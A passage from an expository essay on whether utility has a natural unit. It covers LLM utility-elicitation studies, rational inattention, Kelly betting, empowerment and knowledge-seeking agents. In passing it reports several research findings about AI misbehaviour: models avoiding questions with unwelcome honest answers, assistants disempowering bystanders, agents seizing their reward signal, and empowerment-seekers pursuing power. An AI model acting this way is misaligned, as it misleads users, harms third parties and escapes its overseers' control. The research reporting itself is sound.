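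For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the resulting utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of new pairs, compared with 50.3% when the answers were random. The fit was better for more capable models, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. This is good evidence of a consistent order, but it reveals little about the size of the gaps between utilities, because the accuracy score depends only on which outcome a model prefers. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 would score the same as 0, 0.1 and 2.

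A test with lotteries is more informative about the gaps. Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its prizes. The error was smaller in more capable models, and its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.87. So as models improve, the utilities inferred from noisy choices seem to get closer to those that govern gambles, although the error doesn't disappear.

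None of this fixes a unit. Doubling every mean and standard deviation in Thurstone's formula leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so if each outcome has its own variance, somebody has to set the overall scale by convention. Experimenters also control part of the noise. A language model computes a score for each possible answer, and its software divides the scores by a sampling temperature before converting them into probabilities. Halving this temperature turns a 73% choice into an 88% one, just as doubling the utilities did. Mazeika and colleagues report correlations above 0.99 between the mean utilities at different temperatures, but these can't show that the unit is stable, because the correlation would be perfect even if every utility had doubled.

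Their treatment of answer order also affects the gaps. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first, but it had a definite preference when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. They interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders records it as an even split. But averaging can also hide a real preference. Suppose the model prefers x by 1 nat of log-odds, and whichever option comes first gets another 3 nats. The model then picks x 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, a gap of only 0.20 nats. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, avoid this by estimating position bias separately.

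Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to choose each outcome as often as a simulated panel of six citizens voted for it. Its agreement with the panel's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This method turns disagreement among the citizens into randomness in the model's choices. A vote of five to one becomes a gap of 1.61 nats in those choices, however certain each citizen was.

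### Exchange rates between lives

One of the paper's most striking results does not depend on the unit of utility. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives from each country, then calculated which numbers of lives had equal utility. For GPT-4o, about ten lives from the United States had the same utility as one from Japan. This ratio stays the same if all the utilities are rescaled.

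But the ratio depends heavily on a, which measures how much the number of lives affects the model's utility. If a is 1 for both countries, a ratio of ten requires a utility gap of 2.30 between one Japanese life and one American life. If a is 0.1, a gap of 0.23 is enough. If the noise in the utility difference has a standard deviation of 1, the model would choose the Japanese life 99% of the time when a is 1 and 59% of the time when a is 0.1. A slight preference between countries can therefore produce a large ratio when the number of lives has little effect on the model's utility.

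The wording of the question also matters. Mazeika and colleagues describe the outcomes in their prompt as observations about the world and ask which "implied state of the world" the model prefers. They acknowledge that each model may assume a different background state. A critic who reran the experiment with a reworded prompt found much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions in GPT-4o and its smaller version. One of the paper's authors replied that the new wording implied different states of the world, but agreed that the models have no single utility function. The author also said that letting a model reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

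### Replications in 2026

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, which had to carry out the tasks they chose. Using a Bradley–Terry fit, they found that models avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The effect was 310 Elo points, or 1.78 nats, so a model would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. They also confirmed that more capable models have more coherent and stronger preferences. However, they measure strength by how far the fitted probabilities are from 50%, so the increase in strength could just reflect less noise.

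Money doesn't provide a reliable common unit either. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether six models' numerical answers to different kinds of question could all come from one utility function measured in dollars, and rejected this for every model. The discrepancies were often large relative to the price, and some reversed the model's preference between offers.

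Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, examined whether the fitted utilities predict how well a model performs. They first repeated the fitting procedure with seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. They then had the models compete on writing and translation tasks, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

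The models' work for outcomes they ranked highly beat their work for outcomes they ranked low in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The tasks left room for improvement, since urging the models to make an effort produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. The models also responded to who the sponsor was. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no cause attached.

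## What sets the exchange rate when utility is traded against information?

Some of the noise in people's choices may come from saving effort. Someone who compares two options carefully picks the better one more often, but the comparison takes time and attention. If effort explains the noise, the temperature is an exchange rate, the amount of utility an agent will give up for a nat of information.

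### Free utility

*Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* expresses the trade-off as a single quantity, the free utility. The agent starts from a reference distribution q, which describes its behaviour before it considers the options, and moves to the distribution p that maximises

F(p) = E_p[u] − τ KL(p‖q)

where E_p[u] is the expected utility under p. The solution is the noisy-choice formula, p\*(x) = q(x) exp(u(x)/τ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, take logarithms of the formula and rearrange them to get u(x) = τ ln(p\*(x)/q(x)) + τ ln Z. Substituting this for u in the free utility gives

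F(p) = τ ln Z − τ KL(p‖p\*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are the same. The free utility is therefore highest when p equals p\*, and its maximum is τ ln Z.

The table applies this to utilities of 0, 1 and 2, with equal reference probabilities and τ = 1.

| Probabilities of a, b, c | Expected utility | Information cost (nats) | Free utility |
|---|---|---|---|
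| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9%, 24%, 67% | 1.575 | 0.266 | 1.309 |
| 2%, 12%, 87% | 1.851 | 0.658 | 1.193 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 2 | 1.099 | 0.901 |

The second row is the optimum. At this exchange rate, always choosing c is worse than choosing at random, because eliminating the last few mistakes takes a lot of information.

Behaviour still depends only on u divided by τ, so doubling the utilities or halving τ makes the third row the best one. The rule therefore tells the agent how to behave at a given price without determining the price. (Developers of language models use the same rule when they penalise a model for departing from its original behaviour.)

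Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, suggest where the exchange rate might come from. They start from the well-known puzzle that a limited agent would face a harder problem if it had to calculate the best trade-off between utility and effort than if it simply looked for the best option. They propose that the agent draws options at random, remembers the best so far, and stops when its resources run out, without ever calculating the trade-off. Its choices look noisy to an observer who doesn't see the draws, and the number of draws corresponds to 1/τ.

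The number of draws is a count, so it has no arbitrary unit, but it doesn't produce the noisy-choice formula for every utility function. An agent that prefers c to b and b to a, draws three times with equal chances of each, and keeps the best draw will end up with a 4% of the time, b 26% and c 70%. The log-odds are 1.95 nats for b over a and 1.00 for c over b, so the formula fits only if the step in utility from a to b is almost twice the step from b to c. The agent would produce the same percentages with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 3, because keeping the best draw depends only on the order of the options. Ortega and Braun prove that the two kinds of distribution converge as the draws increase, but this is because both approach certainty of choosing the best option. The best number of draws also depends on how much utility is subtracted for each draw. In their illustration, with values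 from 1 to 10, it is about 35 if each draw subtracts 0.02 units of utility.

Ortega and Braun also apply the formula to events that the agent doesn't control. They treat the maximum free utility, τ ln Z, as the value of a gamble, and use a negative τ for an agent that expects the worst. At τ = −1, an even gamble between a and c is worth 0.57, while b is still worth 1. The agent with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 was indifferent between the gamble and b, so when the formula is used this way, the exchange rate changes attitudes to gambles as well as the amount of noise.

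### Rational inattention

In economics, the corresponding theory is Christopher Sims's rational inattention, in which an agent doesn't know exactly what its options are worth and decides how much to find out and about what. Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* applies the theory to a choice from a list. The agent has prior beliefs about the payoffs and can arrange to receive any signal about them, but it loses λ units of utility for each unit of mutual information between the signal and the payoffs. Mutual information is the average amount by which the signal reduces the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the payoffs. It is 0 if the signal is independent of the payoffs.

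Matějka and McKay prove that the agent then chooses option i, when the actual payoffs are v, with probability

P(i|v) = P₀(i) exp(v_i/λ) / Σ_j P₀(j) exp(v_j/λ)

This is the noisy-choice formula with λ as the temperature. The reference probability P₀(i) is the agent's average probability of picking i over all the payoffs it considers possible. The modeller doesn't have to choose P₀(i) because it is part of the solution.

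Suppose a traveller can take a train with a known value, or a bus that is equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0). This simplifies an example from Matějka and McKay. The table shows the best policy when λ = 1.

| Value of the train | Takes the bus overall | If it is fast | If it is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | 38% |
| 0.60 | 9% | 13% | 5% |
| 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.65, with all payoffs doubled | 19% | 33% | 6% |

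When the train is worth 0.65, the traveller always takes it without looking at the bus timetable, although the bus is the better choice half the time. Doubling the payoffs or halving λ would make the timetable worth checking. Matějka and McKay describe λ as the parameter that "converts bits of information to utils".

Their theory avoids a problem with reference distributions, which tend to depend on how we list the options. Suppose a second bus runs on the same route, and the traveller knows it is exactly as fast as the first. If every option has the same reference probability, the train is worth 0.50 and the buses are fast, the second bus raises the chance of taking a bus from 62% to 77%. A rationally inattentive traveller ignores the duplicate, so the chance stays at 62%. But the reference now depends on the traveller's prior beliefs, so an analyst has to know them.

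Matějka and McKay justify the use of mutual information with a traveller who learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each at the same cost. The total cost is then proportional to the expected number of questions, and λ reflects the cost of each one. They also discuss Sims's 2003 version, in which the agent has a fixed capacity for information instead of a cost for acquiring it. There λ is the shadow price of capacity, the rate at which extra capacity would raise the expected payoff.

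With a fixed capacity, the unit of utility has no effect on behaviour. Suppose an agent earns a reward for guessing which of two equally likely states is true, and can take in at most 0.111 nats. Its best policy is right 73% of the time, whatever the reward. The shadow price is 1 per nat for a reward of 1 and 20 per nat for a reward of 20, so rescaling utility rescales the shadow price by the same factor. The exchange rate would then follow from a measurable limit on the agent. The drawback is that the agent never takes more care when more is at stake.

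### Measuring the price in the laboratory

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) tested both versions. They showed people a screen with 100 red and blue balls and asked them to choose between options whose payoffs depended on the number of red ones. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls and been right every time. Mistakes therefore showed when people thought that being more accurate wasn't worth the effort.

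Dean and Neligh tested whether people decide how much to learn or whether their choices are just noisy. The screen showed 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. Option *a* paid 50 points either way, and option *b* paid slightly more for 51 and less for 49. When there were 51, people chose *b* 28% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added an option *c*, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This raised the share choosing *b* when there were 51 to 56%. The new option made counting worthwhile, and people who counted 51 balls then preferred *b*. The models of Luce and Thurstone can't account for this, because in them a new option can only draw choices away from the others.

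To measure the exchange rate, a second experiment asked 52 people whether there were 49 or 51 red balls and gave them 5, 40, 70 or 95 points for a correct answer. Each point was a one per cent chance of winning $40. Dean and Neligh used chances as the reward because expected utility is proportional to the probability of winning a fixed prize but need not be proportional to money. If people trade κ points for each nat of information, the log-odds of a correct answer should equal the reward divided by κ. The table shows the average results and the exchange rate each one implies.

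| Reward (points) | Correct answers | Log-odds (nats) | Implied price (points per nat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 0.71 | 7 |
| 40 | 71% | 0.90 | 45 |
| 70 | 72.5% | 0.97 | 72 |
| 95 | 75% | 1.10 | 86 |

Accuracy rises with the reward, which rules out a fixed information capacity, but it rises far too slowly for a fixed exchange rate between points and information. At 7 points per nat, people who could win 95 points should have made about one mistake in 700,000 answers, but they made one in four.

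Averages can mislead here, because a group of people with different exchange rates responds to rewards less sharply than any one of them would. Dean and Neligh therefore also compared each person's accuracy at pairs of rewards. Accuracy rose significantly too slowly for a constant exchange rate in 66 of 221 comparisons, and significantly too fast in 8. But 81% of the participants showed no significant departure from the more general theory that people weigh payoffs against some cost of information. They behave as if information has a cost, but the cost isn't a constant number of points per nat.

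The theory did somewhat better when the reward was fixed and the prior odds changed. If the exchange rate is constant, anyone who is 70% sure after looking at the screen when both answers are equally likely in advance should stop looking once one answer is more than 70% likely in advance. About 30% of the people who should have stopped looking always gave the likelier answer, compared with at most 13% of those who should have kept looking.

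The price also depends on what the information is about. In another experiment, people earned $10 for correctly judging whether the number of red balls was above or below a threshold near 50. The reward was the same for 51 balls as for 60, so if the cost depended only on mutual information, people should be equally accurate in both cases. But accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball further from 50. The best-fitting models allowed for this and replaced the constant price with a more flexible cost. Dean and Neligh (2023) keep this conclusion in the *Journal of Political Economy* version. Dewan and Neligh (2019), in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, varied the reward in much smaller steps. Most of their participants also did better for higher rewards, but the evidence on the shape of the cost was mixed.

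The shape of the information cost also affects how utility is measured. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove that, for a given prior, information costs other than mutual information can produce the choice probabilities of any model that adds random noise to utilities. Inferring a utility gap from the log-odds therefore assumes that the cost is proportional to mutual information, an assumption that Dean and Neligh's data contradict.

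### Estimating the price from market data

Outside the laboratory, economists don't control the payoffs, so they have to estimate them together with λ, the exchange rate between utility and information. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, study what choices can reveal in this case. Payoffs appear in the choice formula only divided by λ, so doubling all payoffs and λ changes nothing observable. Kristensen and Zhu also find that the data reveal less if the economist doesn't know what people believed before they chose.

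Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, deals with the scale by convention. The value of accepting a job is α + δ × wage + Ω, where Ω is how well the job suits the worker, and Wang sets the variance of Ω to 1. Workers know the advertised wage but have to find out Ω at a price of λ per nat. If finding out is free, each worker accepts once the wage reaches a personal threshold, and the spread of these thresholds reflects the spread of Ω. If it is costly, workers rely more on the advertised wage, so the wages at which they switch from refusing to accepting lie closer together. The relation is

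δ²V + 2δλC = 1

where V is the variance of the switching wages and C is their covariance with the log-odds of accepting. When λ is 0, V is 1/δ², so jobs about which information is almost free reveal δ. The narrower spread for other jobs then reveals λ.

Wang applied the method to data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. At the estimated price of information, workers accept 2.6% of tasks on average, and a 1% rise in pay increases that share by about 0.29%. According to the model, halving the price of information would raise acceptance to 8.9% and reduce the effect of a 1% pay rise to 0.07%.

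The estimated λ is measured by convention in standard deviations of Ω. But λ/δ is a price in units of the wage, and it stays the same when the payoffs are rescaled, so we can use market data to estimate how much pay a worker gives up for a nat. We could then choose the unit of utility so that λ is 1 and measure everything a worker wants in nats. However, λ differs from one advertisement to the next. Wang finds that it is close to zero when the description specifies both the kind of work and the amount, so a unit based on clear advertisements would be much smaller than one based on vague ones, even though what the worker wants hasn't changed.

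### The price of a bit in joules

Physics provides a price that doesn't depend on the wording of an advertisement. Ortega and Braun explain it with a single molecule in a box, surrounded by air at a constant temperature T. A piston pushes the molecule into a fraction p of the original volume, which fixes −ln p nats of information about where it is. For an ideal gas, this takes work of

W = −kT ln p

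where k is Boltzmann's constant. If the molecule could be in either half of the box and the piston forces it into the top half, p is 1/2 and the work is kT ln 2. Landauer's principle generalises this: resetting a bit of memory uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, in any device. At room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, or 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ per nat.

Real devices use more work than the minimum. Ortega and Braun compare the molecule with a coin, a door and a train that can face north or south. Setting any of these to one of two equally likely positions fixes one bit, but turning a train around takes far more work than turning over a coin. Each device therefore has its own conversion factor between bits and joules, although the same lower bound applies to all of them.

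Landauer's limit is much too low to explain human mistakes. In Dean and Neligh's second experiment, only one of 200 questions counted for payment, so the implied prices are between 1.4 and 17 cents of expected winnings per nat. With electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy for a nat at Landauer's limit costs about 1.7 × 10⁻²⁶ cents, which is lower by a factor of more than 10²⁵. People are evidently saving time and attention. An agent whose only expense was this energy would have a temperature so close to zero that it would hardly ever make a mistake.

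Even an agent at the limit would also need a factor for converting joules to utility. The temperature in the choice formula is kT multiplied by the utility of a joule, which is higher for a starving animal than for a well-fed one. If energy is one of the outcomes the agent cares about, rescaling the utility function also rescales the utility of a joule. The physical bound can therefore help determine the ratio between the utilities of two things the agent wants, but it doesn't set a unit for measuring either utility.

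### Active inference

Active inference expresses preferences in nats, as the logarithm of a preference distribution over observations. The agent scores each plan by adding the expected value of this logarithm to the expected information gain, which is the mutual information between the observations and their hidden causes. The exchange rate seems fixed because both terms are in nats.

The sharpness of the preference distribution now sets the exchange rate. Suppose outcomes a, b and c have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the distribution gives them probabilities proportional to exp(u/τ). One plan leads to c and teaches the agent nothing. Another leads to b and also reveals the result of a fair coin toss, which is worth 0.69 nats. The first plan has an advantage of 1/τ nats in preference. This is 1 nat at τ = 1, so the agent chooses the first plan, but only half a nat at τ = 2, so it chooses the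 second. The agent switches at τ = 1.44, although its ranking of the outcomes and its attitude to gambles are the same at every τ.

The coin is irrelevant to the agent's later decisions. An agent that maximises expected utility would give up nothing to see it, because such an agent values information only for improving later decisions. Adding information gain to the score makes gaining information a goal in itself, and τ determines how much utility the agent will give up for it.

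Modellers often set the sharpness by hand, by writing down log-preferences such as 0, 1 and 2. The agent can instead learn the distribution by counting its observations. If it starts with one imaginary observation of each outcome and then sees a once, b twice and c seven times, its counts are 2, 3 and 8. The gap between b and c is then ln(8/3), or 0.98 nats. With ten times as many observations in the same proportions, the gap is 1.22 nats. Experience sets both the scale and the order of the agent's preferences, so an agent that usually ended up with a would learn to prefer a. This brings back the objection that poverty doesn't become desirable by being common. A researcher can also fit the sharpness to a person's choices, but the result depends on the task and the stakes, as the exchange rate between utility and information does.

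### Kelly betting

In one setting, the exchange rate between information and gain doesn't have to be estimated or chosen. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, asked how a gambler with inside information should bet if the winnings go into later bets. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker pays even money. A gambler who always stakes everything will almost certainly be ruined. One who stakes a fraction f of current wealth on heads multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss, so the average growth per round, in bits, is

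0.6 log₂(1 + f) + 0.4 log₂(1 − f)

This is highest at f = 0.2, where it is 0.029 bits. Wealth then typically doubles about every 34 rounds.

The same number is the KL divergence of the coin's probabilities (0.6 and 0.4) from those implied by the odds (0.5 and 0.5). To see the connection, suppose the gambler divides all their wealth between the two results, with a share b(x) on result x. If the odds imply a probability r(x), wealth is multiplied by b(x)/r(x) when x occurs. With p for the true probabilities, the average growth is

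KL(p‖r) − KL(p‖b)

so it is best to make the shares equal the true probabilities. (Staking 60% on heads and 40% on tails at even money amounts to staking 20% on heads.) The bookmaker's odds are the reference distribution, so no theorist has to supply one.

Suppose the gambler gets a tip before each toss. Half the time it raises the chance of heads to 90%, and half the time it lowers it to 30%, which averages to the same 60%. The best stakes are 80% of wealth on heads after the first kind of tip and 40% on tails after the second. Growth rises by 0.296 bits per round to 0.325 bits, and this increase equals the mutual information between the tip and the toss. A tip that gave the result with certainty would double the gambler's wealth every round.

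A bit of relevant information is therefore worth one doubling of wealth. Counting in pence instead of pounds adds a constant to the logarithm of wealth and leaves its growth unchanged. However, the result holds only if the gambler knows the true probabilities, can stake any fraction of wealth, and reinvests all winnings. The odds must also not respond to the gambler's information, and the bookmaker must not take a cut. If a winning bet of £1 earns 80p instead of £1, the same tip adds only 0.231 bits of growth per round.

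The last condition is that the gambler wants the fastest growth. There is a strong case for Kelly's strategy in the long run, because a gambler who uses it will almost certainly end up richer than one who stakes a different fixed fraction. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that being almost certain to finish ahead is not the same as having the highest expected utility. Kelly's strategy also maximizes expected utility if utility is the logarithm of wealth, but gamblers with other utility functions should bet differently however many rounds they play.

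A very cautious gambler, whose utility from wealth W is −1/W, illustrates his point. If the gambler starts with a wealth of 1, one round of Kelly's strategy gives an expected utility of −(0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8) = −1, the same as not betting. The expected utility is still −1 after a thousand rounds, because the rare heavy losses offset the almost certain large gains. This gambler should stake about 10% of wealth in each round instead of Kelly's 20%.

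Kelly had anticipated part of this objection. He said he used the logarithm for reasons unrelated to how much the gambler values money. Logarithms of wealth add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and the gambler will almost certainly get the average growth. This is a good reply for anyone whose aim is growth, such as a fund manager who will be judged by the fund's size in the distant future, but it doesn't answer Samuelson's point about people with other aims. For the cautious gambler, the tip is worth 0.17 bits of guaranteed growth per round, although it contains the same 0.296 bits of information.

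## Do preferences reduce to information measures?

Kelly's gambler can measure gains in bits because the bets pay out in money, which the gambler already wants. A stronger claim is that information measures could replace preferences, so that we could work out what an agent wants just from the probabilities of what happens to it.

### Swapping the outcomes

Suppose one treatment gives a patient a 90% chance of cure and a 10% chance of death, and another gives a 10% chance of cure and a 90% chance of death. Both have an entropy of 0.469 bits, because entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which outcome each belongs to. Any other measure that uses only the probabilities also has the same value for both treatments, so it cannot express the patient's preference for the first.

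This rules out using the logarithm of an outcome's probability as its utility, since both treatments would then have an expected utility of −0.469 bits. We could instead score each treatment by its probability of cure, but we would already be assuming that cure is better.

KL divergence from a chosen distribution can distinguish the treatments. If that distribution gives cure a probability of 99%, the first treatment diverges from it by 0.21 bits and the second by 5.51 bits, so picking the treatment with the smaller divergence is right. If it gives death a probability of 99%, the two values are swapped. If it gives both outcomes 50%, each treatment diverges by 0.53 bits. The formula is the same in all three cases, so the preference comes entirely from the chosen distribution, as it does in active inference.

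The argument doesn't rule out log-odds of choice. If a patient picks the first treatment 99 times out of 100, the 99% describes the patient's choices, not the outcomes, and a patient who wanted to die would choose differently. It also doesn't rule out the random targets of Castagnoli and Li Calzi or the second measure in Bolker's theorem. But all three express an agent's existing preferences as probabilities, so they don't derive preferences from anything else.

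*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a version of the argument for mutual information. Suppose a person is equally likely to have either of two goals. A device delivers the goal the person pursues 90% of the time, and otherwise fails in the same way for both goals. An observer who sees the result learns 0.9 bits about the goal on average. If we rewire the device to deliver the other goal instead, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person's chance of success falls from 90% to zero. A high chance of success guarantees that the observer learns something (at least 0.53 bits in this example), but however much the observer learns, the person may have no chance of success.

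### Empowerment

Some agents might still have preferences that reduce to information, because information is all they value. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv look for a universal utility function to replace those that designers write separately for each task. They take a hint from the board game Othello, where having more available moves is usually an advantage. An agent's n-step empowerment is

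max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

where A₁ to Aₙ are its next n actions, Sₙ is what it senses afterwards, I is mutual information, and the maximum is over all probability distributions for the actions. This is the capacity of the channel from actions to later observations, or the number of bits the agent could send to its own future senses by acting on the world.

When every action has a certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. An agent facing four doors to four different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the doors lead to the same room, it has 1.58 bits, and if all four do, it has 0 bits. Noise also reduces empowerment. If each of two buttons produces its own result 90% of the time and the other button's result 10% of the time, the agent has 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit without noise.

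Empowerment has a natural zero and doesn't need a temperature. But the relabelling argument still applies, because empowerment counts the results an agent can bring about, whether good or bad. A patient choosing between two medicines that both cure the disease can't affect the result, so the patient's empowerment is zero. Replacing one medicine with a poison raises it to 1 bit.

Looking further ahead doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a cured patient can reach any of eight distinguishable situations, while a dead one can reach none. With two medicines, the patient has eight possible futures, or 3 bits. With one medicine and one poison, there are nine, counting death, or 3.17 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment would take the medicine, because being alive leaves it more options, but it would give something up to have the poison available. Klyubin and colleagues summarise their principle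 as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", which allows that other things may not be equal.

### Sensors and horizons

Someone also has to decide which results count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It doesn't if we look only at which page is visible afterwards, but it does if we include the feeling in the hands. They count only differences the agent itself can sense, so empowerment depends on the agent's sensors.

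In one experiment, an agent moves on a grid and senses the rough direction of a signal source as one of 16 readings. An evolutionary algorithm searches for the set of movements with the highest four-step empowerment. The empowerment it finds is exactly 4 bits near the source, the base-2 logarithm of 16, and 2.81 bits farther away. Allowing longer jumps raises it to 4 bits in all six places tested, where only the sensor limits it. The paper also subtracts a small penalty for complexity and describes the penalty's exact size as arbitrary.

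If movements are continuous, an agent with perfect senses could distinguish infinitely many results, so *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the sensor to keep the capacity finite. In the simplest case, with one reading and normally distributed noise, a signal with 15 times the variance of the noise gives 2 bits, and cutting the noise variance to a quarter raises this to 2.97 bits. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) warns that if outsiders define the states, an agent may specialise in the quirks of their description.

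The horizon n can reverse the ranking of situations. Suppose one junction leads to eight dead-end rooms, and another leads to four halls that each open onto four further rooms. One step ahead, the first junction offers 3 bits and the second 2. Two steps ahead, the first still offers 3 bits, but the second offers 4. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, predicts that the formalism will have the same structure in most situations apart from "minor niche-dependent parameters". The horizon is one such parameter, and changing it from one step to two in this example reverses the agent's preference.

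### Empowering other people

Several researchers have proposed AI assistants that maximise the empowerment of the person they help, since this doesn't require knowing the person's goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that channel capacity doesn't account for people's limited rationality, whether they attain their goals, or how to combine the empowerment of several people.

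Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example of the second problem. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant lets the person reach any one goal at any one step, or none at all, which allows 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits. Another assistant blocks every goal but lets the person flip one of seven useless switches, or none, at each step. This allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 courses of events, or 9 bits, so an assistant that maximises empowerment would offer the switches.

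That example is contrived to make empowerment fail. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal, so no influence could be useless. They ranked the situations by empowerment and by a measure based on how reliably a person could attain each goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Empowerment is therefore some guide to how well people can get what they want, even though it contains no information about what they want.

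*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested how such assistants affect other people. In simulated 5-by-5 grids, an assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued a separate goal. The researchers measured the mutual information between each person's actual actions and the situation three steps later. This quantity can be less than the channel's capacity.

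Assistants trained to increase the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities, compared with an assistant that acted at random. Assistants trained to infer and pursue the user's goal did so more often, in 49% to 96% of layouts. The gap was widest when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment-trained assistant had already accounted for them when calculating the user's options.

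Yang and colleagues also tried adding the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weights. In the layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and had no significant effect on it in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. Although both people's empowerment was measured in bits, Yang and colleagues note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

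*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that an agent that seeks empowerment for itself often seeks power, because it prefers places where more of its actions make a difference. It would seek power even if the extra control served no other goal.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposes an agent that values learning instead of influence. The agent has no teacher and receives no rewards, and its only goal is to explore its world. It chooses the actions for which its predictions about the resulting observations have the highest entropy.

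Suppose the agent thinks a lever is equally likely to turn on a lamp or do nothing. The outcome of pulling the lever has an entropy of 1 bit. The outcome of rolling an eight-sided die that the agent knows to be fair has an entropy of 3 bits, so the agent rolls the die and keeps rolling it. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau admitted that this agent may stare at television static forever.

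The later agent in Orseau et al.'s *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* instead maximises the expected KL divergence of its updated beliefs from its earlier ones. An observation counts only if it helps the agent distinguish between hypotheses about the world. The die is then worth 0 bits, and the lever is worth 1 bit until the agent pulls it and learns what it does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two definitions coincide when the agent considers only deterministic worlds, because every surprise then rules out some hypothesis.

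Orseau sees an advantage in knowledge-seeking agents over agents that maximise reward, which may learn to take control of the reward signal. A knowledge-seeking agent can't deceive itself by creating its own information, because it already knows what that information would be. He thinks knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

The agent's values still depend on choices made by its designer. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) give the agent a finite lifetime, so anything it would learn later has no value. Its prior beliefs give each possible world a weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that world on a reference computer. If the program for a working lever is 3 bits longer than the program for a useless one, the odds are eight to one against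 a working lever, and pulling it is worth 0.50 bits. A different reference computer could give the two programs equal lengths, which would make pulling the lever worth 1 bit.

Leike and Hutter also show that the entropy-seeking agent can avoid knowledge if it uses the raw probabilities of its observations instead of rescaling them to sum to 1. In their example, action α reveals which of two equally likely worlds the agent is in, but the world ends 90% of the time before the agent observes anything. Action β always produces the same observation unless the world ends, which happens half the time. With raw probabilities, α scores 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 20 = 0.432 and β scores 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5, so the agent prefers β, although β teaches it nothing. Rescaling changes the scores to 1 for α and 0 for β.

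A knowledge-seeking agent's preferences reduce to information, but only because its designer gave it no other preferences. It would be indifferent between two equally informative experiments even if one cured the subject and the other killed them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats knowledge-seeking as a special case in a general class of utility functions for AIXI, an idealised learning agent that normally maximises reward. In that framework, an agent can have preferences other than a desire for information.

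### What a bit is worth

Most agents want information for what they can do with it. Suppose someone wins £100 for correctly calling a fair coin. Without information, the expected winnings are £50. Seeing the result before calling raises them to £100, so this one bit is worth £50. Seeing the results of ten other coins would provide ten bits but leave the expected winnings at £50.

Even information about the right coin may be worthless. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the player should call heads. A report that is right 80% of the time gives 0.10 bits of information about the result. But after a report of tails, the probability of heads is still 69%, so the player calls heads anyway and gains nothing from the report.

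Free information never lowers expected utility, because an agent can always ignore it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses this result, known as Good's theorem, to argue that agents with many different goals have a reason to acquire information. The theorem doesn't determine how much any piece of information is worth, which depends on the goal.

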